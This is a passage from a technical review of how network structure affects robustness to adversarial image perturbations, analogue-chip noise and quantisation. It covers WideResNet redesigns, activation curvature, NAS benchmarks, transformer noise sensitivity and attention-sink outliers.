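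Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it and saved more parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues cut the stage's width from 10 to 4 and then scaled the whole network up and down. It scored 54.1 per cent under PGD with 4.3 million parameters and 55.4 per cent with 68.1 million, so making the network about sixteen times larger added only 1.3 points under this training recipe. Removing the last stage altogether, however, left the network about two points worse than the standard design.

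They attributed the improvement to a lower gain. Their theory bounds the gain of a network with random weights by a product that grows with the width of every layer and exponentially with depth. Measurements on the trained networks supported this only in part. Narrowing the middle stage also lowered the overall gain but did not make the network more robust, evidently because the network lost capacity it needed.

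*RobArch* (2023) reported that a much shorter last stage also helps in the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. It found that combining settings that were each best on their own could make the network less robust, so a designer can't assume that published improvements will add up.

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and redesigned the WideResNet block. The standard block has two 3×3 convolutions. They replaced it with a "bottleneck", which has a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, and then split the 3×3 convolution into groups of channels, with each group passing its result to the next. They also added squeeze-and-excitation, a small unit that rescales each channel by its own number, computed from the whole image. Passing results between groups produced the largest single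 gain, 2.0 of the full redesign's 3.7 points under PGD.

They also found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones that needed the same amount of computation. That conclusion is less secure than the one about blocks, because they trained by default using TRADES with a penalty weight of 6, and Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wide networks were under-trained for stability at that setting. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the difference.

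Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar rule on ImageNet, where few others had tested structure. For each stage except the last, they divided the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions by the number of blocks, then averaged the results. In ResNet-50, the first three stages have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so the average is 32. The most robust of their randomly sampled networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, which again favors deeper, narrower networks. They also found that a network should shrink the image gradually in its first layers, using overlapping convolutions instead of cutting it into separate patches.

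The table gives the improvements on CIFAR-10 at roughly equal parameter counts, all at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Change in structure | Parameters (millions) | Attack | Robust accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower last stage, wider earlier stages (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | 66.5 → 68.1 | AutoAttack | 49.2 → 50.0 |
| The same, trained with TRADES | 66.5 → 68.1 | AutoAttack | 51.8 → 53.5 |
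| The same, with 500,000 extra images | 66.5 → 68.1 | AutoAttack | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Redesigned block (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | 267 → 270 | PGD, 20 steps | 56.8 → 60.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 redesigned by the ImageNet rules (Peng and colleagues) | up to 267 | AutoAttack | 65.0 → 66.3 |

All five changes helped, and the block redesign helped most. These results come from PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, but the redesign also gained 3.3 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the result does not depend on PGD alone. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Peng and colleagues report much larger improvements under AutoAttack, such as a rise from 39.8 to 46.3 per cent for ResNet-101.

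Training still made more difference than structure. The standard network in the first three rows went from 49.2 to 61.0 per cent, with no change in structure, when it was trained with the extra images and a method that could use them. The smallest structural improvement in the table also came with those extra images. Similarly, the redesign by Peng and colleagues gained 1.3 points here but only 0.4 when they applied it to the 2023 record-holder, which had stronger training. Better data may provide some of the same gains as better structure, though this pattern appears in very few results.

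The studies also disagree about squeeze-and-excitation. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary version reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 unless they put an extra skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that it improved robustness on ImageNet by 2.1 points under PGD. They attributed the disagreement to the reduction ratio, which sets the size of the unit's internal layer, because the earlier study used a ratio of 16 and they used 4. But when they varied the ratio on a WideResNet, the unit reduced robustness only at ratios above 32. A ratio of 16 should therefore have been harmless, so something else must also differ between the studies.

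### The shape of the activation function

ReLU, the usual activation function between layers of weights, has a sharp corner at zero. GELU and SiLU have similar shapes but bend smoothly, and replacing ReLU with either adds no parameters. Peng and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under a 10-step PGD attack at 4/255, from 30.6 per cent to 33.1 with GELU and 34.1 with SiLU. However, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth functions helped only with some datasets and training settings, and they kept ReLU in their own design.

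Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how sharply the function should bend. They used three families of smooth functions, one of which is

f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is largest at x = 0, where it equals α/2. A larger α gives a sharper bend, and the function approaches ReLU as α goes to infinity. In the other two families, the maximums are α/4 and α, respectively.

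They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 50 in each family and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three families gave different curves when plotted against α, but nearly the same curve when plotted against the maximum second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy was highest when that maximum was between 4 and 10. This range was also best with a larger WideResNet, on CIFAR-100 and with three methods of adversarial training. They trained only once per setting, so small differences within the range mean little.

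SiLU is the function above with α = 1, so its maximum curvature is 0.5, and GELU's is about 0.8. Both are far below the best range, so the smooth functions that did well on ImageNet may still have too little curvature.

Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature limits what a network can express, but that can't be the whole reason. Changing α from 1 to 10 in the function above has the same effect as multiplying its input by 10 and dividing its output by 10. The network's weights can do both, so networks with either value of α can compute the same functions. α changes where training starts and which of those functions it tends to reach. Their other explanation, that too much curvature makes the loss sharper with respect to the weights, fits this better. On this reading, the activation function is part of the architecture but acts much like a training setting.

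### Adversarial training for every network in the set

These studies all modified existing designs. Wu, Liu and colleagues instead adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201 and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of ImageNet images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, using three random seeds per dataset. The roughly 58,000 training runs took 107,000 GPU hours. Each run lasted 50 epochs and used seven-step PGD at 8/255 to perturb the training images. They then tested the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

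On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40 to 70 per cent. This range must refer to the smaller budget of 3/255, since the most robust network scored 69.8 per cent at that budget and only 53.7 per cent at 8/255. Very weak networks account for much of the 30-point spread, so it may overstate how much structure matters.

The search space includes cells that barely work because most of their six edges are deleted. Wu, Liu and colleagues picked the most robust network for each number of deleted edges. The last column divides accuracy under PGD by accuracy on unaltered images, to show what share of correct answers stay correct under the attack. All figures are percentages.

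| Deleted edges | Unaltered images | FGSM, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Share surviving PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 61 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 69.3 | 48.0 | 61 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 68.3 | 47.1 | 60 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 60 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 60 |

The best network with four deleted edges scores only 45.6 per cent under FGSM, so cells like these fill the bottom of the range. Nobody would use one, since it misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images. About 90 per cent of the 15,625 possible cells have two deleted edges or fewer, and the best networks with none, one and two differ by only 1.2 points under PGD. The table shows only the best network in each group, so it understates how much ordinary networks vary. Some cells with no deleted edges are probably weak too, because they contain only skip connections and pooling, which have no weights to learn.

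The last column shows that the share of correct answers that survive the attack hardly changes, even between a network that classifies well and one that classifies very badly. In these five networks, structure determined how well the network learned to classify, and accuracy under attack rose and fell with it.

The rankings of all 6,466 networks fit this account. Among the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 had a Spearman correlation of 0.985. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a network that can't classify ordinary images can't classify attacked ones either, and including such weak networks widens the range of accuracies. Wu, Liu and colleagues note that the two rankings agree less well near the top. Even so, a search using only accuracy on unaltered images found a network within half a percentage point of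 the most robust one under PGD.

The accuracy these networks reach on unaltered images without adversarial training is a good predictor of how robust they become with it. It had a correlation of 0.970 with their accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, whereas the PGD results of Jung and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.382.

Adversarial training also made the networks' rankings far more consistent. The rankings on the three datasets agreed closely, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 had a correlation of at least 0.91 with accuracy under 14 of the 15 standard corruptions at their most severe. The exception was changed contrast, with a correlation of −0.57, one of two corruptions the networks could not handle at that severity.

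These networks are small and were trained briefly, and the best of them misclassifies a fifth of unaltered images. Adversarial training requires a lot of capacity, so it is not surprising that the ability to learn determines the ranking here. In larger networks, structure can do more than help a network learn. The block redesign of Huang, Lu and colleagues raised accuracy on unaltered images only from 85.5 to 86.6 per cent, but it raised the share of correct answers that survived PGD from 66 to 70 per cent.

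## Which structures withstand analogue noise

The errors on an analogue chip are random, so they partly cancel when a column of the crossbar adds them up. The architecture sets how many products go into each sum, so it can affect how much the errors cancel. This effect has no equivalent in adversarial attacks.

### How many products a column adds

Suppose a column adds n products. Each contributes s to the correct result, plus an independent random error with standard deviation e from its weight. The correct result is ns, and the combined errors have a standard deviation of only √n · e, so

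signal / noise = ns / (√n · e) = √n · (s/e)

A 3×3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products for each output, and a 1×1 convolution over the same channels sums 64. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of products, so it is three times higher for the 3×3 convolution (√576 = 24 and √64 = 8).

This calculation assumes that the useful contributions all have the same sign, which is roughly true when the input contains the pattern a filter has learned to detect. If the signs were random, the signal would grow as √n, as the noise does, and the 3×3 convolution would have no advantage. Its advantage is larger for output noise, which enters each column's sum only once, however many products there are. The 3×3 convolution's signal-to-noise ratio is then nine times better if the contributions have the same sign, and three times better if their signs are random.

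Summing more products can also make a network less robust. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) simulated four ImageNet networks without hardware-aware training. VGG-19, by far the largest, tolerated errors best when each device's error was proportional to its conductance, but when every device had the same expected error, it was much more sensitive than expected for its size. The researchers traced this to a single layer that adds 25,088 products. Most of the network's weights are close to zero, so with equal errors they add noise but very little signal. The best structure therefore depends partly on the memory device.

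### Every NAS-Bench-201 network on a simulated chip

Bessalah and colleagues built AnalogNAS-Bench to compare architecture search programs, and it is also the most complete test of how network structure affects robustness to analogue noise. The table gives the quartiles of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, across the NAS-Bench-201 networks, using each network's mean over 25 runs.

| Condition | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
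|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 87.45 | 90.41 | 91.82 |
| Simulated chip, ordinary training | 33.99 | 60.70 | 75.39 |
| Simulated chip, hardware-aware training | 81.70 | 85.49 | 87.55 |

Noise made accuracy differ widely among networks that were almost equally accurate without it. The middle half of the networks spanned 4 points of accuracy on a digital processor and 41 on the analogue chip. Hardware-aware training reduced the span on the chip to 6 points, close to the digital figure. It also raised the Kendall correlation between the chip and digital rankings from 0.33 to 0.66.

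Tolerance of rounding did not predict tolerance of noise either. Accuracy after rounding to 8 bits had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy on the noisy chip, whether or not the networks had been trained with rounding. Bessalah and colleagues conclude that standard quantisation methods do not capture analogue noise. However, 8-bit rounding barely disturbs these networks, and their ranking stays close to the digital one (a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95). Rounding to 4 bits would have been a fairer test, because it causes about as much error in a single multiplication as the crossbar simulated by Rasch and colleagues.

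Bessalah and colleagues looked at the networks with digital accuracy above 90 per cent. They called the quarter that lost the least accuracy to noise (12.75 points or less) robust, and the rest non-robust. 1×1 convolutions made up 9.5 per cent of the operations in robust networks and 26.1 per cent in the others, a difference of about one per six-edge cell. More than half of the cells with no 1×1 convolution were robust. Adding 3×3 convolutions also improved robustness, up to about four per cell.

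These results fit the signal-to-noise argument, and Bessalah and colleagues give a similar explanation, that 1×1 convolutions use less of the crossbar. But a 3×3 convolution also has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution, so the robust networks may simply have been larger. The evidence for the other operations is weaker. Skip connections made up 20.9 per cent of operations in robust networks and average pooling 19.9 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected if the five operations were chosen at random. Both were more common than in the non-robust networks, but some of that difference arises because a cell with fewer 1×1 convolutions must have more of the other operations.

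Size and the choice of operations do not fully explain the differences in robustness between networks. In one pair, both cells contain two 3×3 convolutions, one 1×1 convolution, one skip connection and two average-pooling operations, so they have the same number of weights. Only the positions of the operations differ, yet on the noisy chip one network was 86.02 per cent accurate and the other 44.27 per cent. Across the whole set, paths through robust cells typically combined 3×3 convolutions with skips or pooling, while paths through fragile cells often included 1×1 convolutions. However, the pair was picked from thousands as a striking example, and the 25 runs redraw the chip's noise without retraining the network, so another training run might give a smaller gap.

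### Networks that training could not rescue

After hardware-aware training, 80 per cent of the networks were more than 80 per cent accurate. Many of the rest had lost much of their accuracy to noise before this training. Networks that had scored below 20 per cent on the noisy chip averaged 65.72 per cent afterwards, with a standard deviation of 23.53 points. About a third of them improved greatly, mostly to 80–85 per cent. By contrast, 83 per cent of the networks that had scored above 70 per cent under noise reached more than 85 per cent.

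Some networks in the low-scoring group may have been poor classifiers even without noise. Bessalah and colleagues therefore looked separately at networks that scored above 90 per cent digitally, fell below 20 per cent under noise and stayed below 40 per cent after hardware-aware training. In these networks' cells, 31 per cent of the operations were 1×1 convolutions and only 13 per cent were 3×3 convolutions. Many of their paths consisted entirely of skips and pooling, which have no weights for hardware-aware training to adjust. This is the best evidence that structure matters on analogue hardware, because these networks were accurate on a digital processor and the standard remedy for noise failed.

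The results for drift are similar. The next table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for networks with digital accuracy above 80 per cent and noisy accuracy above 70 per cent.

| Time since programming | Ordinary training | Hardware-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14.33 | 1.59 |
| 1 hour | 24.63 | 2.32 |
| 1 day | 35.76 | 3.44 |
| 30 days | 47.54 | 5.27 |

No structure in the set could make up for a lack of hardware-aware training. With ordinary training, even the most stable network lost 21 points in 30 days, four times the average loss after hardware-aware training. But the worst network with hardware-aware training still lost 45 points, so structure still mattered for the weakest designs.

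Networks that resisted drift had more 3×3 convolutions and skip connections, with or without hardware-aware training. Pooling was more common in networks that tolerated the initial noise, but after hardware-aware training it was more common in those that drifted badly. These results support using few 1×1 convolutions but don't establish one best mix of operations.

All of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks, one dataset and one simulated device. The noise level was also fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for changing noise. The dataset may be the most serious limit. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* found in simulations that networks trained on ImageNet were far more sensitive to device errors than networks trained on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits.

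### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

In 2023, Rasch and colleagues had already run a similar test on 11 larger networks, with up to 108 million parameters, using their simulated phase-change chip. Six were convolutional, two were transformers that process text (BERT and ALBERT), and three were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The recurrent networks predicted text or transcribed speech.

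To compare different tasks, they rescaled each accuracy so that 100 meant matching the digital network and 0 meant random guessing. The table gives the range of scores within each family.

| Family | Copied directly, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware training, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware training, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (6) | 83.4–93.5 | 97.2–100.3 | 92.9–98.6 |
| Transformer (2) | 66.8–83.9 | 97.8–99.8 | 94.0–98.9 |
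| Recurrent (3) | 98.4–99.4 | 99.4–99.8 | 98.9–99.6 |

Recurrent networks hardly needed hardware-aware training. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports a similar result on real hardware, where a recurrent speech network with 45 million weights ran on phase-change devices without any hardware-aware retraining. Recurrent networks multiply by large, dense matrices, which should tolerate noise better according to the signal-to-noise argument. Convolutional networks often have small matrices. DenseNet-121, which combines small matrices with 121 layers, had the largest loss after a year and seemed the most affected by errors in the weights.

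The number of parameters explains less. WideResNet-50 has nearly three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but scored lower after hardware-aware training, 97.2 against 98.7. BERT did better than the much smaller ALBERT, but ALBERT's weight sharing could matter as much as its size. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so any error in programming a weight recurs at each layer instead of being independent.

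Each family did different tasks, so the table can't separate the effect of structure from that of the task. Recognising one of 1,000 kinds of object may need more precision than predicting text. Rasch and colleagues gave the convolutional ImageNet networks an advantage by keeping their first convolution and last layer digital, but these networks still did worse than the recurrent ones.

Rasch and colleagues also increased one kind of error at a time until the overall error of a multiplication rose from 15 to 20 per cent. Noise on the inputs and outputs of the crossbar did much more damage than errors in the weights, and convolutional networks were affected most. Most earlier studies had simulated only the weight errors. Networks varied widely in how much phase-change noise they tolerated. The noise could rise to 3.3 times its normal level before one recurrent network lost 1 per cent of its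 accuracy, but only to 1.2 times for ResNet-18.

### Noise in one layer at a time

Adding noise to the whole network at once can't show where the damage starts. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added random noise to the output of one layer at a time and measured accuracy. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, the amount of noise at which accuracy falls halfway from its maximum to random guessing. They ran more than 490,000 experiments, all with small networks.

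When LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, used batch normalisation, its first and last layers were the least robust to noise of a fixed size. Batch normalisation rescales the values passing between layers to a standard range. Without it, the pattern was less regular and the last two layers were unusually robust. When noise affected every layer, batch normalisation made LeNet-5 more robust, raising its midpoint noise level on all four image datasets, but made a fully connected network less robust, lowering its midpoint noise level on all five datasets.

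Networks learned to withstand this noise mainly by enlarging their weights so that the signal was much stronger than the noise. With batch normalisation, the average weight in a layer of LeNet-5 became 13 to 51 times as large as in a version whose weights had a fixed limit. Enlarging the weights works much less well on a crossbar. The chip scales each column to its largest weight, so making every weight ten times larger would not change the stored conductances.

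When the noise was instead proportional to the signal, some layers withstood a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ with a loss of no more than 10 points. Borras and colleagues showed that the network had learned to use only two kinds of value, near zero and very large, which remain easy to tell apart under this noise. This robustness largely disappeared when the noise also reached the last layers, which decode those values.

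Such tests are useful for deciding which layers to protect. Running a layer N times and averaging the results cuts independent noise by a factor of √N. Borras and colleagues compared running every layer twice with using the same total number of runs mostly on the sensitive layers. Under very heavy noise, favouring the sensitive layers raised accuracy from 57.2 to 62.4 per cent for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2 to 87.1 per cent for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, both without batch normalisation. The architecture was the same in each comparison, so the gains came from knowing which layers were sensitive.

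### The weak points of transformers

A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information across words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Attention layers start by multiplying each word's representation by three weight matrices, called query, key and value. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) added simulated phase-change noise to one kind of matrix at a time in BERT and several related models. The query, key and value matrices were the most sensitive, and the feed-forward layers were the least.

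The number of products per sum can't explain this, because BERT's query, key and value matrices add exactly as many products as its first feed-forward matrix. The difference is in how the model uses the result. Rahman and Qian compared attention with and without noise in a RoBERTa question-answering model, and found that noise spread attention over more words and that the disturbance grew towards the last layers. Later calculations may be accurate and still use information from the wrong words.

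Even without retraining, noise affecting the whole model reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 points when the models classified sentences. When they had to find the exact answer in a passage, RoBERTa lost 6 points and BERT lost 1 to 2. These figures are averages of three simulated runs.

One small transformer has given similar results on a real chip. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports that average accuracy on seven language tasks was only 1.8 per cent below the digital model's. Hardware-aware training improved accuracy by 4.4 per cent. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent over 30 days, but recalibrating the chip reduced that loss to less than 1 per cent. The model has only 7.1 million unique weights on the chip.

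Retraining very large models as Büchel and colleagues did may take too much compute. An alternative is to keep the most sensitive parts digital. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* tested this on language models that replace each feed-forward layer with many small networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. In OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, putting only attention (3.88 per cent of the parameters) on the simulated analogue chip did more damage than putting 87.5 per cent of the experts there (81.5 per cent of the parameters). This comparison exaggerates how sensitive attention is to noise, because every word passes through attention but only a few of the experts.

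Architecture is a useful guide to which parts of a model to protect from noise. At 2.5 times the normal programming noise, OLMoE's average accuracy fell from 63.17 to 49.74 per cent when the whole model ran on the analogue chip. Keeping attention and the output layer digital, which together hold 5.37 per cent of the parameters, raised accuracy to 56.71 per cent, recovering about half of the loss. But it also made the model far less energy-efficient. The fully analogue model produces an estimated 23,900 tokens per joule, compared with 124 for the mixed model and 11 for the fully digital one. An architecture with no noise-sensitive parts would therefore be worth much more than the accuracy figures suggest, because it could run entirely in analogue and keep that efficiency.

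The order in which a model generates words can affect its robustness to analogue noise as much as its architecture does. Feng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, which generates text from left to right, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of the same depth and width. When the main multiplications ran on analogue chips, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8 to 51.2 per cent, while LLaDA's fell from 70.2 to 62.8. To test the cause, they forced a small diffusion model to finalise one word either at the start or eight rounds later. The resulting error in the rest of the text measured 0.835 when the word was finalised at the start and 0.265 when it was finalised later.

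LLaDA needed 256 rounds of refinement to get that score. With 64 rounds it lost 40 per cent of its digital score, more than Llama's 32 per cent. With 512 rounds it lost only 4 per cent, but each answer took nearly eight times as much time and energy as with 64.

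## How structure changes the damage done by quantisation

Rounding error grows with the range of the numbers being rounded, so a few huge activations can make all the others much less accurate. Some architectures produce such activations much more than others. The problem can be severe in transformers, but it hardly affects the small convolutional networks of NAS-Bench-201 at 8 bits, which is one reason their 8-bit ranking did not predict their ranking under analogue noise.

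### One large value sets the step for all the others

Under the rounding rule given earlier, the step from one level to the next is s = 2b / (2^q − 2), where q is the number of bits and b is usually the largest value in the group. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, its rounding error is equally likely to be anything from −s/2 to s/2, so the variance of the error is s²/12.

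If the largest value in a group is 1 and the chip uses 8 bits, the step is 2/254, or about 0.008, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.197. Adding one outlier of 60 raises the step to 120/254, or about 0.47. Every value between −0.236 and 0.236, including the 0.2, then becomes zero because it is less than half a step from zero. By the formula, the error variance grows 3,600-fold. With 4 bits, the step would be about 8.6, and every value smaller than 4.3 in magnitude would become zero.

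Setting b to 1 would keep the small values accurate but shrink the outlier to 1, and networks rely on their outliers. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which setting about 0.1 per cent of activations to zero raised a language model's perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

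Quantising values in smaller groups, each with its own step, limits the damage. This is easy for weights, because a chip can use a different step for each column and rescale the column's sum afterwards. It is harder for activations, whose outliers usually sit in a few input channels. The products from all channels are added into one sum, so rescaling that sum cannot correct for a different step in each channel.

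### Why attention encourages outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced many of these outliers to softmax, the function that sets the weights in an attention layer. For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight on token i is

e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Softmax makes the attention weights positive and sum to 1, so an attention head (one of several parallel units in the layer) can't give every token a weight of zero. Sometimes, though, the head works best by adding nothing to a token. In training, it learns to come close to this by putting nearly all its weight on an uninformative token, such as a comma, and making that token's contribution almost zero. Such a token is called an attention sink.

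For this to work, the comma's score must be far above the others. Another token gets a thousandth of the comma's weight if its score is 6.9 lower, and a millionth if it is 13.8 lower. No finite gap brings the weight to exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap. Normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the attention layer, so the feed-forward layer before it has to produce enormous values to keep the gap wide. In BERT, more than 97 per cent of the outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues recorded occurred at commas, full stops and separator tokens. In an image transformer, most occurred at uninformative patches, often in the background.

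Parts of the architecture other than softmax also contribute to extreme activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the largest activations through Llama 2 7B, counting each attention or feed-forward layer as one block. These activations appear in block 4 of 64 and persist because every block adds its output to a running total. Block 62 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The feed-forward block that creates them multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input in certain directions. Changing the normalisation suppressed the extreme activations but left the attention sinks in place, so a network can have sinks without outliers.

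### Letting a head do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes to attention. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then cuts them back:

clip( (ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1 )

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, even without a huge gap in scores. Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged but multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the token and switches the head off when it is near zero.

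They trained each version from scratch, then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits without further training. The table shows results before and after rounding. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

| Model and measure | Standard attention | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters, perplexity | 15.84 → 21.18 | 16.29 → 37.20 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
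| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity | 12.13 → 990 | not tested | 12.21 → 29.95 |
| Image transformer, accuracy (per cent) | 80.75 → 69.24 | 80.89 → 79.77 | 81.01 → 79.82 |

These effects are large for such small changes. The gate added less than 0.009 per cent to BERT's size. The unquantised models performed about equally well, so the smaller losses after quantisation can't be explained by the modified models being weaker to begin with. Even with the gate, the larger OPT model's perplexity still more than doubled after quantisation.

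Clipped softmax made the smaller OPT model worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest, rose from 1,778 to 19,728. This may be part of the reason. Rounding does more damage when the largest value is large relative to the typical one, so shrinking both may not help.

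A more radical change is to replace softmax. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, used

max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

which gives a weight of zero to any token with a score of zero or less. This removed attention sinks completely. In a model with 340 million parameters, it also cut the largest activation from 240 to 36. When they rounded that model's weights to 3 bits, perplexity rose from 24.3 to 31.5, compared with a rise from 23.9 to 34.6 for softmax.

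Softpick had no such advantage at 1.8 billion parameters. Its perplexity was worse than softmax's both before rounding (17.9 against 15.1) and at 3 bits (21.8 against 19.2). Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for both functions, so better settings might close the gap. The tests also used GPTQ, which doesn't round activations, so they don't measure the main benefit one would expect from removing activation outliers.

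### Gates in larger language models

Gated attention has worked better at scale. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. It also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, whereas adding extra experts with twice as many parameters as the gate lowered it only to 5.96. Designers therefore have a reason to use the gate even if they don't plan to quantise the model.

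*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction in a model with 410 million parameters, where the largest single activation is 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. Neither figure measures accuracy after rounding, though, and the OPT result shows why activation size can't be used as a substitute for accuracy.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy after rounding and found a second kind of outlier, which gated attention does not remove. These outliers occupy the same few dimensions for almost every token, and the researchers think they control the scale of the other entries. The normalisation in these models divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so one large entry shrinks all the others. For example, in a vector of ninety-nine 1s and one 100, normalisation turns each 1 into about 0.1.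 The network then multiplies the large entry by a tiny weight, as low as 0.004 in one model, so it has little further effect.

If that is right, a network needs another way to rescale its activations before it can work without outliers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried two. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned constant just before normalisation, so the running total no longer has to contain the large values. GatedNorm multiplies each normalised value by a factor between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute from the input. They trained three mixture-of-experts models with about 24 billion parameters, all with gated attention, and rounded weights and activations to a 4-bit floating-point format. The table gives average scores on 11 tests. SmoothQuant, used in the last column, reduces activation outliers by moving part of their scale into the weights.

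| Normalisation | Unquantised | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

The model lost 1.36 points from rounding with GatedNorm and 1.82 without it. The difference is less than half a point, and another training run might change it. Most of GatedNorm's lead at 4 bits existed before rounding. The benefit was clearer on a test of school mathematics in several languages, where the ordinary model lost 7.4 points and the GatedNorm model lost 2.9.

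PreAffine cut the largest activation from 1,960 to 988 but lost the most accuracy. It moved the outliers into the normalisation step instead of removing the need for them. All three models had gated attention, so the comparison can't show how much gating contributed at 4 bits.

### Linear attention, experts and depthwise convolutions

Qiu, Huang and colleagues also compared ordinary attention with linear attention, which does not use softmax, in models with 2 billion parameters. The largest activation was about 6,000 with ordinary attention, 1,800 in a hybrid with three linear layers for every ordinary one, and 510 with linear attention alone. The linear and hybrid models also predicted text slightly better. State-space models, which carry forward a running summary of earlier text, lack softmax too and so avoid one cause of outliers. They may still quantise poorly, because the outliers in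 fixed dimensions persisted even with linear attention.

Using experts does not seem to determine how large a model's outliers are. Among the large mixture-of-experts models that Qiu, Huang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-235B-A22B has activations above 1,000, while those of Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, peak at 38.5. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) identifies another source of outliers, an average shared by all tokens that grows during training. Separating out that average before rounding improved 4-bit training in Qwen3 models both with and without experts.

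Many compact convolutional networks are sensitive to quantisation because they use depthwise layers, which filter each channel separately. Each output of a 3×3 depthwise filter sums only nine products, compared with 576 for an ordinary 3×3 convolution over 64 channels, so rounding errors have less chance to cancel. If the channels also have very different ranges, a single quantisation step size will suit few of them. Giving each channel its own step size solves this second problem, but it doesn't help the rounding errors cancel.

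### Removing outliers without changing the structure

Liang and colleagues dispute that outliers require a new architecture. They fed random noise to a trained language model and found activations above 1,000, whereas an untrained copy given real text produced none above 10. They conclude that outliers do not depend on data, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a trained network can produce them without meaningful input. The training text could still have shaped the weights that cause them.

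Their remedy is a penalty added to the training loss:

average of ( |activation| / 3 )⁴

An activation of 3 adds 1 to the sum used to compute this average, and an activation of 30 adds 10,000. The penalty therefore lets ordinary values vary freely but strongly discourages extreme ones. In Swin-T, an image transformer, the largest activation after training was 534 in the standard version, 126 with a gate and 15 with the penalty. The penalised network was also the most accurate, at 81.4 per cent, against 81.2 for the standard version and 80.7 for the gated one.

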